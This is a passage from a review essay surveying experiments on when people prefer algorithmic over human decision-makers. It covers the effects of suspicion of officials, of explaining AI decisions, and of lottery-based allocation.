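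Chugunova and Luhan also measured how trusting their participants were, and this did not predict whether they chose the human or the machine. But their three questions were about general rather than institutional trust. Participants who thought it easy for humans to be unbiased were somewhat more likely to choose the human, but the evidence is weak (significant only at the 10% level). Participants may also have liked the survey more than the machine, since they were in effect choosing between the views of several hundred people and those of one stranger. Chugunova and Luhan point out that participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

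### Giving people a reason to suspect the human

Researchers can't randomly assign distrust of officials in general, but they can give some participants a reason to suspect one particular person and see whether those participants are more likely to choose the machine.

Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, offered this choice to people recruited through the online research platform Prolific. The researchers first asked 118 people, without prompting any suspicion, whether they would rather have an experienced manager or an AI program judge their job application. On average, participants rated the AI as more impartial, at 4.2 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is). Yet 76.7% chose the manager. They also believed that the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job, and one complained that the machine "doesn't take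 into account my charm". Applicants evidently want more than impartiality from whoever judges them, including a chance to win that person over.

In the next experiment, 369 people chose between a human and a program to make decisions about hiring, lay-offs, university admission and loans. The human always had preferences about characteristics such as race, gender, age or class. Of the participants whom these preferences favoured, 63% chose the human, compared with 19% of those whom they disadvantaged. In a third group, who knew that the human was biased but not in which direction, 63% chose the program.

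The third group's result is the most informative. Self-interest is enough to explain why people avoid an official who is biased against them or are happy with one who is biased in their favor. Claudy and colleagues asked which procedure people would prefer if they wanted to secure the job or the loan, a wording that encouraged them to think about winning. People in the third group didn't know which way the bias ran, so they had less to gain from avoiding it. Most still chose the program, which suggests some regard for impartiality itself.

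But the researchers had also assured everyone that the program took no account of demographic characteristics. Real applicants get no such assurance, or get it from the people who bought the software. Claudy and colleagues left it out of a further experiment, in which they asked 318 people to imagine applying for a job as a store manager, either as someone whom others in the trade respect or as someone they look down on. An AI interviewer was the choice of 19.3% of the first group and 41.4% of the second, so most people in both groups still chose the human. The prejudice was also vaguer than in the earlier experiment, so one can't tell how much of the difference between the two experiments' results comes from the missing assurance.

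Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021), in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, used a decision with higher stakes. During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, they ran four experiments with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore. Participants imagined that they were ill and had to choose between a hospital where a doctor decided which patients had priority and one where an algorithm did. Some participants first read about the unequal toll of the disease.

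The largest experiment had 1,060 participants, about half Black and half White. The text about inequality reported that African Americans made up 33% of Chicago's population but 72% of its COVID-19 deaths, and mentioned evidence that White doctors tend to under-diagnose Black patients. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the doctor) to 5 (definitely the algorithm). Reading the text raised the average from 2.02 to 3.09 among Black participants and from 2.06 to 2.40 among White participants. Black participants moved from a clear preference for the doctor to near indifference.

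A later experiment asked 860 Americans to choose between a doctor and an algorithm, and did not mention bias among doctors. Of those who read about racial gaps in death rates, 26% chose the algorithm, compared with 19% of those who did not. Among Black, Latino and Indigenous participants, the figures were 33% and 21%, so even in the group with the most reason for suspicion, two-thirds of those who read about the gaps chose the doctor. The overall effect is rather fragile, since it falls just short of significance (p = 0.073) when people who failed the attention and comprehension checks are included.

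There is little evidence that these people turned to the algorithm because they distrusted doctors. Bigman and colleagues measured trust in physicians in one of the American experiments, and it did not explain the effect. Belief in doctors' authority, for example in a patient's duty to obey a doctor she disagrees with, did fall among Black participants who read about the disparities. That fall accounted for about a tenth of their shift towards the algorithm (0.06 of 0.55 points).

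The Singapore experiment makes distrust of doctors seem even less likely to be the main cause. In it, 416 students read that low-paid foreign workers in crowded dormitories made up over 95% of the country's cases. Hospital doctors are unlikely to be blamed for overcrowded dormitories, but the students' preference still shifted towards the algorithm, from 1.96 to 2.41. The effect was confined to those who placed themselves relatively low in society. Perhaps thinking about an unfair society makes people want impersonal procedures in general. *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference* (Wu, 2025) reports a similar result from seven experiments with 961 participants, in which blaming inequality on external causes increased people's preference for algorithmic decisions in settings including healthcare and recruitment.

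The researchers in these experiments gave participants reasons for suspicion, but Pethig and Kroenung relied on any suspicions participants already had. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, they offered unemployed Americans a 50-cent bonus if an evaluator rated their job prospects above those of a randomly chosen rival. Participants chose whether an algorithm or a research assistant would evaluate them. The researchers described the assistant as a man to some participants and as a woman to others, and did not mention bias. Of the 76 women who took part, 66% chose the algorithm when the alternative was a man and 39% when it was a woman.

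They then asked 164 women to imagine applying for their dream job. This time 46% chose the algorithm over a man and 25% chose it over a woman. Differences of 27 and 21 points are large for a one-word change in a description, and they presumably reflect what women have come to expect from male evaluators. That makes this the closest of these experiments to the situation of someone whose distrust comes from experience.

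The samples are small, however. In the dream-job experiment, the first 119 women produced a gap of 44% to 31%, which was not significant, and the researchers then recruited 200 more people of both sexes. They disclose this and say it was because more participants than expected had failed a comprehension question, but adding participants after seeing a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely. Men also chose the algorithm more often when the human was a woman, by about 10 points in each experiment, although neither difference reached the usual threshold of significance. The effect in women may therefore partly reflect a general wariness of the other sex.

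Pethig and Kroenung think women choose the algorithm because they consider it more objective than a man. A further experiment, in which 288 women imagined applying for a new role at their own company, supported this explanation. But the researchers asked about objectivity after the women had stated their preference, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

Pethig and Kroenung based the bonus experiment's questions about participants' backgrounds on those of the Austrian public employment service, which had developed an algorithm to predict whether unemployed people would find work. The specifications the service published in 2018 showed that the algorithm predicted lower chances for women than for men with the same characteristics. Pethig and Kroenung paid everyone the bonus without evaluating anyone. If they had used the Austrian algorithm, women who chose it to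 escape a man's prejudice would have received lower scores because they were women, and would have perceived as legitimate a procedure that had little normative legitimacy.

The table sets out the experiments that asked for a straight choice, with the share of participants who chose the machine.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Less reason for suspicion | More reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
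| Claudy and colleagues, four types of decision | Human biased for or against the participant | 37% | 81% |
| Claudy and colleagues, job interview | Participant respected or looked down on | 19% | 41% |
| Pethig and Kroenung, cash bonus, women only | Female or male evaluator | 39% | 66% |
| Pethig and Kroenung, dream job, women only | Female or male evaluator | 25% | 46% |
| Bigman and colleagues, choice of hospital | Text about racial gaps in deaths left out or included | 19% | 26% |
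| Chugunova and Luhan, sharing of earnings | Human shares the participant's or the partner's taste in paintings | 63% | 65% |

Suspicion raises the share of people choosing the machine in every row, though negligibly in the last. It creates a majority for the machine only in the two experiments with the largest shifts, since most people in Hamburg chose the machine even without suspicion. The evidence is therefore fairly good that distrust of a human reduces people's objection to a machine, but much weaker that it usually leads them to prefer one.

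These figures are also getting old. Three of the four papers appeared before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chugunova and Luhan presented their work at conferences in 2019 and 2021. If aversion has faded as much as Zehnle and colleagues found, more people in both columns would probably choose the machine today. It is hard to guess whether suspicion would still make as much difference.

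### Suspecting a person and suspecting an office

In all of these experiments, suspicion falls on the human and not on the machine. In Claudy and colleagues' admissions example, the biased officer and the unbiased program belong to the same university. A participant who thought the university itself was untrustworthy would wonder who had programmed the software, but the description leaves little room for that doubt. The woman with the food stall, by contrast, distrusts the kind of office that would run the program.

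None of the experiments measured institutional distrust, so they provide little evidence on this question. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, lists institutional distrust, opacity and concerns about autonomy among the reasons people may underuse AI that would benefit them. This is the opposite of what one would expect if distrustful publics welcomed machines, but it fits what Biały and colleagues found about trust in institutions.

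The experiments also offer no third option, although somebody who fears a prejudiced official might prefer a different official to a machine. Pethig and Kroenung's results suggest this, since 61% of the women in the bonus experiment and 75% in the dream-job experiment chose the human over the machine when the human was a woman.

The same goes for race. In a conjoint experiment, participants choose between options that differ in several respects at once, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. One such experiment, on decisions by public agencies, found that people, especially minority citizens, preferred bureaucrats from racial minorities to AI. When no such bureaucrat was available, minority citizens had no clear preference between AI and a bureaucrat from another group. This fits poorly with the idea that distrustful people prefer machines, because the people with the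 most reason to expect bias did not clearly prefer AI even to officials they might suspect. A choice between only those two options would also have left out the minority bureaucrats they preferred.

People who prefer a machine when researchers mention human bias may also lose that preference when they are told that the machine is biased. In a study of how schools should allocate resources, among parents who had read about algorithmic bias, those it would most directly disadvantage were the most opposed to algorithms. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that AI can look less problematic to people when a debate dwells on human failings, even if the AI system is itself biased. The researchers warn that anyone who wants the public to accept a system may find it easier to talk about bad officials than to show that the system is fair.

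This suggests that the experiments measure a comparison that is easily swayed by what participants are told. People who hear only about the prejudiced doctor or the snobbish manager learn something true about human decision-makers but nothing about the machine. Someone who has followed the news about both might well end up with her original preference. A better test would give participants reasons to suspect the human, the machine, both or neither, and would first measure how much they trust the organisation that employs the human and owns the machine.

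### Letting a human have the last word

Public agencies seldom choose between a human alone and a machine alone. In many cases, an official reviews the software's recommendation. People generally like this arrangement almost as much as a purely human decision. Moritz and colleagues found a correlation of −0.16 for fully automated decisions about staff and applicants, but only −0.04 when the algorithm assisted a human, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found a similar pattern in court. Participants rated AI judges' decisions as less fair than human judges' decisions, both in procedure and in how they treated people, but viewed decisions made by a human and an AI together much like those of a human judge. It seems that people will mostly accept a machine's involvement if a human also takes part in the decision.

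Human review could backfire with distrustful people. If the permit official can overrule the program, people still have a reason to bribe him, and the woman has lost what she liked about the program. One would therefore expect human review to reassure distrustful people less than it reassures others. Chen and colleagues found that human review had a limited effect among Black liberals, which is weak evidence for this.

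People can also value an official's discretion. Claudy and colleagues' applicant who relied on charm wanted a decision-maker with some discretion, and so would anyone with an unusual case. Chugunova and Luhan found that participants who had earned more than their partner by effort or talent were more likely to choose the human. They suggest that these participants may have expected a human's view of fairness to favour high earners, although further tests did not support this.

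### What participants knew about the reasons

In the experiments by Claudy, Bigman and Pethig and their colleagues, participants chose before any decision was made, and nobody told them whether the doctor, the manager or the algorithm would give reasons afterwards. In Hamburg the decisions were real, but neither the humans nor the algorithm explained them. Because none of these experiments included explained decisions for comparison, they could not test either tolerance of opacity or benefit from opacity, even if a large majority chose the machine.

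Participants may also have made assumptions that the researchers didn't intend. Someone who chooses a doctor over an algorithm may assume that the doctor will explain the wait if asked and that the algorithm won't. The choice is then partly about explanations. Others may have assumed that the hospital would have to explain either kind of decision. The choice alone doesn't show which assumption a participant made.

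Participants in these experiments also learned more about some machines than others. Claudy and colleagues told participants that the admissions program would judge them solely on their academic qualifications, which makes it more like Porter's published rule than a black box. This was one of the programs that 81% of people chose over a hostile human. Only 41% chose the AI interviewer over a manager likely to look down on them, and the only description of its criteria was "an advanced algorithm". The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the description made the difference, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that people like a machine better when they know less about it.

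## Experiments that vary how much is explained

To test whether a missing explanation makes a machine's decision more acceptable, researchers have to keep the machine the same and change what people learn about it. Many have done this, but in different ways. Some gave or withheld the reason for a particular decision, as if the permit office had included the line about the junction in only one of two letters. Others described how a system works or what data it uses, or warned people about its risks. Only the first approach directly tests for a benefit from opacity, since the woman with the food stall could read a long description of the program and still not know why it refused her.

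### Does mystery make AI more attractive?

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are usually keener to use it. They first compared 27 countries. In six further studies they tested people's knowledge of AI and asked, for example, how inclined students were to use it for their assignments. When the researchers asked 301 people to guess the result, 64% expected people who know more about AI to want to use it more, and only 17% expected them to want to use it less.

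People who don't understand AI seem to find it magical when it does something they think requires a human quality, such as predicting whether a joke is funny. People who know about pattern matching are less impressed. Yet the less knowledgeable generally thought AI less capable and less ethical, and feared it more. Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal.

This is about as close as the research comes to showing that people like AI because they can't understand it, but it is weak evidence about how people react to refused permits. The researchers compared people who already knew different amounts, so they didn't test how an explanation changes anyone's mind. Knowing little about AI is also different from distrusting institutions. A programmer, for example, may be convinced that the council is corrupt.

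In the last study, the pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, and more knowledgeable people were keener. Measuring the distance from a stall to a junction is surely such a task. An applicant also has to live with what the program decides, unlike someone who has chosen to use a tool and enjoys it as magical. Tully and colleagues cite an experiment by Tomaino and others in which customers turned down by an algorithm were less dissatisfied if they learned the overall goal it served.

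### Explanations that lower acceptance

A forecasting experiment provides better evidence that explanation can do harm. In *Keep It Mystic?*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues gave laboratory participants advice from a simple but optimal algorithm, and explained its principles to only some of them. Those who got the explanation understood the algorithm better but thought its advice less valuable, used it less and made worse forecasts.

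In *The risk of algorithm transparency* (2022), the same team gave people identical advice from algorithms that differed in complexity and in how much participants learned about them. The effect depended on whether a person thought the algorithm's complexity suited the task. People used advice much less when they considered the algorithm too simple.

Since the advice was identical, the explanation must have put people off. But these participants were deciding whether to use a tool, not being ruled on by an authority. Simplicity might well have the opposite effect on how people see a permit decision. A forecaster may doubt that a short formula can beat his own judgement, but an applicant who suspects bribery has reason to like a short rule because it leaves little room for favours. The tedious tax code in Porter's example appealed to people for the same reason.

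People can also object to what an explanation reveals. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told workers on Mechanical Turk that a new algorithm would decide who earned a qualification that gives access to better-paid tasks. They showed the workers how often the algorithm made mistakes about different demographic groups, and varied how openly they described its development. Workers thought the algorithm less fair if it made more mistakes about some groups than others, and greater transparency strengthened this effect. The study examined education, computer literacy and demographics, but not trust in institutions.

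Explanations may also raise privacy concerns. In an experiment on social scoring systems, which rate people on their behaviour, transparency increased people's feeling that the system invaded their privacy, and this weakened their intention to comply. The woman might react the same way to a letter that cited her bank balance and her brother's unpaid fines, since she would learn both why she had lost and that the office had been looking into her family.

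The political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht found in experiments on political decisions that disclosure can lower acceptance. This fits Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's idea that people see open disagreement among politicians as a sign of self-interest. But in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* (2020), she and Karl de Fine Licht argue that explanations are key to making AI decisions seem legitimate. The two positions are compatible because an authority can give a reason for a decision without disclosing every argument that preceded it.

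Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran an experiment in Britain in which people read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions, handled either by humans or by a government using AI. Some descriptions of the AI stressed its efficiency. Others emphasised the risk that nobody could properly assess its decisions, that the government would come to depend on it, or that citizens could not challenge it. Descriptions of efficient AI raised trust in government but made people feel less in control. When the descriptions emphasised a risk, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply.

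A government might gain some acceptance by saying nothing about the risks, but the gain would be fragile, because learning that the system was opaque was one of the things that put people off. The experiment suggests that people accept an opaque system more readily while they haven't noticed that it is opaque. It doesn't show that they value opacity. Wuttke and colleagues measured how reading about AI affected people's trust in government, so their main findings don't show whether people who already distrusted the government reacted differently.

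### What happens when the letter gives a reason

The most direct test is Henning and Langenbach's German experiment, in which a specific reason raised fairness ratings by 0.82 points for human decisions and 1.22 for machine ones. This larger gain for machine decisions is the opposite of what we would expect if people liked them partly because they are unexplained. The lead of human decisions shrank from more than 0.47 points in the letters without specific reasons to 0.17. For university admission it was only 0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

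Most similar experiments also found that explanation helps. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) reports two experiments on algorithms that the police use to make recommendations to citizens, in which any kind of explanation increased trust. An earlier summary of the work, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), describes the increase as major. In an experiment with 1,005 participants, telling people what else they could do increased trust a little further.

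Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, found that explaining a decision increased trust more than giving people access to the algorithm. Explanation also increased trust in the human decision-maker, which suggests that people don't judge the program and the office entirely separately. The effects differed between the visa and welfare-fraud scenarios. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study and also found that explanation increased trust.

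*Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports a Finnish experiment with 3,245 citizens and 842 senior administrators. It concerned child protection, a more sensitive subject than permit decisions. Transparency made decisions seem more legitimate to both groups, but had a larger effect on the administrators. Officials who judge by their own reactions may therefore overestimate how much transparency will reassure the public.

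Describing an algorithm can make people more willing to accept it, even without a reason for the particular decision. In a survey experiment with representative samples from six countries, most people preferred a human to an algorithm across ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. Briefly describing the data behind the algorithm cut the majority for the human by 11 percentage points. Briefly describing the human's expertise increased it by only 3, and describing both cut it by 8. The description of the data probably worked partly as an advertisement, since people learned from it that the algorithm had solid data behind it. They might have reacted differently to a description of patchy or outdated data. The experiment's main finding about individual differences concerns people's previous experience with algorithms, not their trust in institutions.

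Explanations might help machine decisions more than human ones because mach, decisions seem harder to understand to begin with. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived Opacity Increases Algorithm Aversion in the Workplace*, found that employees are averse to algorithms partly because they see algorithmic decisions as less transparent than human ones. Bonezzi and colleagues have shown that this impression is partly an illusion, because people wrongly think they understand human decision-makers better. Someone who gets an unexplained refusal from an official can imagine a reason, such as caution about traffic. Few people can do that for a program, so they learn more from a program's explanation.

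This could work differently for a distrustful person. The woman with the food stall also thinks she understands the official, but she imagines his reason is a bribe. That counts against him, and she has no such story about the program. This may explain why she prefers an unexplained program to an unexplained official. That preference gives her no reason to object if she then learns about the junction from the program.

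Some experiments vary whether people can give feedback as well as how much they are told. In *When AI moderates online content* (Molina and Sundar, 2022), 676 people judged the moderation of posts that might contain hate speech or suicidal thoughts. A human, an AI or both moderated the posts. Participants got no information about the process, information only, or information and a chance to give feedback. Letting people give feedback to the algorithm increased their trust by making them feel they had some influence.

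That is closer to voice than to explanation. The distinction matters for distrustful people because Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's experiment suggests that voice can backfire when the decider is self-interested. A feedback button could easily annoy someone who thinks the company collects feedback only for show. Molina and Sundar measured trust in the moderation, which doesn't show whether prior distrust of the company would reverse the effect.

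### How little an explanation needs to contain

Some of the German letters contained an empty explanation, such as that the authority allocates daycare places under "the applicable regulations". Parents could not learn from it why their child had not got a place, but it still raised fairness ratings by 0.39 points for human decisions and 0.30 for machine ones, between a quarter and a half of the increase from a specific reason.

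In the university scenario, participants even rated a human decision with the empty explanation as fairer than one that set out the admission criteria. Those criteria were much longer than the rules in the other two scenarios, and Henning and Langenbach suggest that they may have overloaded people. They cite Kizilcec's experiment, in which too much information about an algorithm reduced trust. The university result gives some support to saying less, but the empty explanation still did better than none.

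The police experiments also support this, since the kind of explanation made little difference. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* suggests that people may be responding to the government's effort. If so, an explanation works partly as a courtesy, as Tyler's theory would predict.

People may not need to read an explanation for it to affect them. In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found that believing they could get an explanation made people feel that they understood an algorithm. The belief gave them a sense of power, and the false sense of understanding could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. The citizens Hibbing and Theiss-Morse describe want a similar kind of accountability, which is available on request but which they seldom use. A town could get much of the benefit of explaining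 its decisions by offering explanations on request, for example through a telephone number printed on each refusal.

Explanations that take little effort to give can weaken the link between perceived and normative legitimacy, because an unfair program can cite the applicable regulations as easily as a fair one. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with human review of algorithms, which closed the fairness gap even when the human barely looked at the case. They warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process seem legitimate. Real information about how a system works doesn't always help people judge it either. In experiments on predictions by simple models, people who could see how a model worked were no better at following it when it was right. They were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to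 take in.

### When the result matters more than the reason

Several experiments found that explanation makes little or no difference. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine surveys about decisions by companies. Notices and impact statements, which regulators often recommend, did not generally make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate, but good outcomes did. A right to appeal helped when the outcome was bad. Most of these gains disappeared when the algorithm used an arbitrary or morally dubious factor, such as the day of the week or race.

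A notice or an impact statement doesn't necessarily tell people why they were turned down, so Martin and Waldman's study doesn't directly test the effect of giving reasons. It does suggest that procedures can't make up for criteria that people find offensive. A company with such criteria would have a motive to hide them, but hiding them would hardly benefit the public. The study focused on the features of the decision, not on whether the people judging it trusted institutions.

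In the Mechanical Turk experiment, Wang and colleagues told some workers that they had passed and others that they had failed. Passing increased the algorithm's perceived fairness more than the absence of group bias did. The effect of passing was weaker among better-educated workers.

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, varied both outcome and transparency across four scenarios with 929 participants. They expected moderate transparency to work best, because too little would leave people guessing and too much would confuse them. Instead, the outcome was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness, trust in the AI, acceptance and willingness to use it. They found evidence against an overall effect of transparency, using a statistical method that, unlike an ordinary significance test, can provide evidence that an effect is absent. The effect of transparency did,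 however, depend on how human the task seemed.

*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* also reports no clear effect of explainability among 1,921 people from 20 countries. An older study, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues' *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, presented participants with bad news such as refused loans and frozen bank accounts. The style of explanation mattered mainly when participants could compare several styles, which real applicants usually can't do because they get only one letter.

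These null results are hard to reconcile with the 1.22-point difference in Germany, but the experiments tested different things. Henning and Langenbach compared a refusal that gave no reason with one that gave the specific reason. Esch and colleagues compared degrees of transparency, and some of their outcomes were favourable, which matters because people who get what they want have little need for a reason. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* reports three experiments with 1,135 people in China in which accountability mattered most to the legitimacy of AI decisions when citizens lost something, and effectiveness mattered more when they gained. Because perceived legitimacy chiefly concerns whether people accept decisions that go against them, the German result is probably the better guide. Even if the null results are right, they are evidence against the idea that opacity increases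 legitimacy.

### Does distrust change the effect?

Nearly all of these results are averages, which could hide a different response among a distrustful minority. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether giving or withholding a machine's reasons affects people who trust the institution differently from people who don't. The main studies looked at other differences between people or measured other kinds of trust.

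| Study | What people learned more about | What the researchers examined about people |
|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | Not varied | Knowledge of AI |
| Lehmann and colleagues | How a forecasting algorithm works | Whether its complexity seemed appropriate |
| Wuttke and colleagues | Efficiency and risks of AI in government | Trust in government after reading |
| Henning and Langenbach | Reasons for a decision | Attitudes to the administration, asked at the end |
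| Wang and colleagues | How an algorithm was developed | Education, computer literacy and demographics |
| Esch and colleagues | How an AI allocates resources | Trust in the AI |

The closest thing to a test is a 2023 experiment in Belgium by Kleizen and others, described in a review by Biały and colleagues. General information about the ethics of government AI had little effect on people's trust in it or support for it. Their existing trust in government and their views on AI and privacy were better predictors of their answers. This suggests that general information won't win over distrustful citizens. But the experiment doesn't show whether they would also ignore a specific reason for why they were refused something, which is much easier to check than a general promise to behave ethically.

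A field experiment on Mechanical Turk in 2023 also recorded people's trust in institutions beforehand. An algorithm or a member of staff assigned about 1,500 American workers to a better-paid or a worse-paid task, and the workers then read experts' comments about AI or about fashion. Positive comments about AI made workers slightly more willing to see it used in public policy several days later, even if they had been sceptical of it before. But the published comparison divides workers by their earlier views on AI, not by their trust in institutions, and the comments discussed AI in general rather than giving reasons for a decision. Some of the workers who got the worse task from a human did want reasons, and one asked, "What did Daniel base his decision on?"

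The theory of easily faked explanations predicts that an empty explanation, such as one that only cites the applicable regulations, will do little for people who expect officials to lie, because anyone can give one. A specific reason that they can check, such as the distance to the junction, should keep much of its effect.

Henning and Langenbach may already have the data to test this. They asked participants about their attitudes to the administration, but their main results compare reasons, scenarios and demographic groups. If distrustful people found unexplained decisions more legitimate, these data should show it. If a quarter of participants distrusted the administration and a specific reason had no effect on them, it must have added 1.22 / 0.75 ≈ 1.63 points for everybody else to produce the average gain of 1.22. About 425 people received each version of the machine's letter. Judging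 by the scatter in the published results, the estimated difference in the reason's effect between distrustful people and everybody else would have a standard error of about 0.2 points. A difference of 1.63 would be about eight times that, and it would be larger still if reasons made the distrustful quarter think worse of the machine.

However, participants described their attitudes to the administration after reading its letters, and a curt refusal may itself have made some of them more distrustful. Wuttke and colleagues' results show that a short description can easily change trust in government. A new experiment should therefore measure trust first, preferably some days before the letter arrives, so that the questions about corrupt officials aren't still fresh in people's minds.

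## Experiments on deciding by lottery

A fair lottery excludes good reasons as well as bad ones, so experiments with lotteries show how far people accept a decision only because it is impartial. They are mainly evidence about whether people prefer machines to officials, because a lottery also takes the decision away from an official. They are weaker evidence about whether people tolerate unexplained decisions, because people who accept a lottery know that nobody is withholding reasons from them.

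### Poor offers from people and from chance

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject small offers even though they lose money by doing so. In 1995 Sally Blount found that participants would accept less if they believed a random device had set the offer than if they believed it came from a player who would keep the rest, since a small offer from a random device is bad luck rather than an insult. *Rituals of Reason* (Bouacida and Foucart, 2022) cites further experiments by Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) as evidence that lotteries help make unequal outcomes socially acceptable.

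This result is evidence that people prefer machines, at least when the human gains at their expense, as the woman with the food stall believes the official does. But rejecting an offer is also a way to punish whoever made it, and punishing a computer is pointless. Someone who accepts two dollars from a random device may think the division unfair but see nothing to gain by refusing. The game doesn't test the effect of opacity, because nobody explains the offer in either case.

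### Voting against the lottery

Blount's participants had no say in where their offer came from, and people are less keen on chance when they can choose. In 2021 Bouacida and Foucart asked 1,324 people on Mechanical Turk to vote on how to award a $1.60 bonus to half of them. One option was always a lottery, in which each participant had a bet on whether each of five numbers in the next day's Washington DC lottery would be odd or even.

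The other option was one of three procedures that involved no explicit draw. In rock-paper-scissors, each participant had a fixed sequence of five moves, which the researchers played against everyone else's. In the paintings procedure, participants saw five pairs of paintings and guessed which one in each pair a particular researcher preferred. In the last procedure, called Time, each participant got a five-digit code based on a time of day, and a complicated algorithm ranked the codes by their odd digits. Participants had to click a button to see most of the algorithm. In some versions participants chose their own bets, moves, guesses or times, and in others the researchers supplied them.

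All of these procedures were about as unpredictable as the lottery, since people who expected to win did no better than people who expected to lose. But rock-paper-scissors and the paintings look like contests that a clever person might win. They fit Jon Elster's remark in *Solomonic Judgements* (1989) that "rather than accept the limits of reason, we prefer the rituals of reason." Elster had earlier lectured on the use of randomness in individual and social decisions in *Taming Chance* (1987).

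The votes fit his remark well. Participants chose rock-paper-scissors or the paintings over the lottery in 61% of votes, but only 43% of those offered Time preferred it.

People might have voted for whichever procedure they expected to win, as happens in some experiments of this kind. Protte (2025) re-examines a 2005 experiment by Hoelzl and Rustichini in which people chose by vote between a lottery and a bonus for performance. When the task was difficult and money was at stake, most people apparently expected to do worse than others. Protte argues that motives other than money may also have affected those votes. In Bouacida and Foucart's experiment, expectations explain only part of the result. About half of the participants thought they would do better without the lottery, as one would expect if nobody had an advantage. Of those who expected to win the lottery and lose the alternative,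 45% voted for the alternative.

An earlier pilot supports the same point with known odds. Bouacida and Foucart (2020), in *The acceptability of lotteries in allocation problems*, offered 197 people a choice between rock-paper-scissors and a coin toss, and 66% chose the game. They told some participants exactly how often their moves would win. Of those whose odds were worse than even, 58% still chose the game. This choice cost them at most about seven cents on average, because the prize was $1.40 and even the worst possible sequence won 44.8% of the time.

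It isn't clear that people like these games because they reward merit. In one version of the 2021 experiment, Bouacida and Foucart told people, after they had chosen their moves, that the losers at rock-paper-scissors would get the bonus. When the researchers placed the lottery bets, 73% voted for this reversed contest, compared with 74% for the ordinary one. People may value playing itself. Bouacida and Foucart admit that people may also have overlooked such an odd rule, and they left this version out of their later analysis.

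Taking part also made the lottery more attractive. Its share of the vote rose from 39% to 50% when people could place their own bets, although this didn't improve their chances. In a second pilot, 89 people chose between rock-paper-scissors and a game in which they called heads or tails themselves, and only 42% chose rock-paper-scissors. Tyler similarly found that people like to have a say in a procedure, but here their say had no predictable effect. An authority could presumably exploit this preference by letting people make meaningless choices.

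### An algorithm designed to look unreasonable

The Time procedure is the most relevant to opacity. Bouacida and Foucart's *Rituals of Reasons* (2024), a guide to replicating the experiments, explains that they deliberately made its algorithm arbitrary, complicated and intractable. They had in mind real systems such as the one that allocated French students to universities between 2009 and 2017, using an algorithm that the government did not publish.

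The first experiment suggests that most people prefer an open lottery to a baffling algorithm, but a second experiment in August 2023 casts doubt on this. It had 577 participants from a representative American sample, and 55.9% of those offered Time chose it over the lottery, which is only just significantly above half. Bouacida and Foucart (2024) report in *Rituals of Reason* that they had not expected this result. In *Data Analysis for the Paper* (2024), they explain that they still consider it the more robust result because the sample was better.

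The table gives the share of participants who chose each procedure over the lottery. In the second experiment, everyone chose their own moves or time but had their lottery bets placed for them, so the middle column shows the version of the first experiment with the same arrangement.

| Alternative to the lottery | First experiment, all versions | First experiment, matching version | Second experiment |
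|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 62% | 74% | 78% |
| Paintings | 60% | 66% | – |
| Time | 43% | 46% | 56% |

Part of the gap between 43% and 56% comes from the design. In the first experiment, Time got about 47% of the vote when the researchers placed the lottery bets and 40% when participants did. The remaining difference between the matching versions, 46% and 56%, could be chance. Overconfidence about Time may also account for some of its majority in the second experiment, where 63% of participants expected to win by it and 54% expected to win the lottery. One can safely conclude only that people are fairly evenly divided between an open draw and an algorithm that makes no sense to them.

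The comparison between Time and rock-paper-scissors is more reliable, because Time did much worse in both experiments, by 18 points in the first and 22 in the second. Both procedures were unpredictable and neither used a draw. They differed mainly in whether participants could understand what was happening. If inscrutability generally made people like decisions better, Time's bizarre algorithm should have done better than rock-paper-scissors.

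This is only indirect evidence against a benefit from opacity, because nobody compared the same algorithm with and without an explanation. Time is also more arbitrary than opaque. Anyone who clicked the button could read the whole algorithm, and a loser could in principle work out why her code ranked low, though she would have learned nothing worth knowing.

In the paintings procedure, by contrast, participants learned which paintings the researcher preferred but not why. In that respect he was somewhat like an opaque model, yet 60% still chose to guess his taste rather than rely on the lottery. But they had no obvious reason to suspect him, since he had no stake in who won and had recorded his choices before the experiment began.

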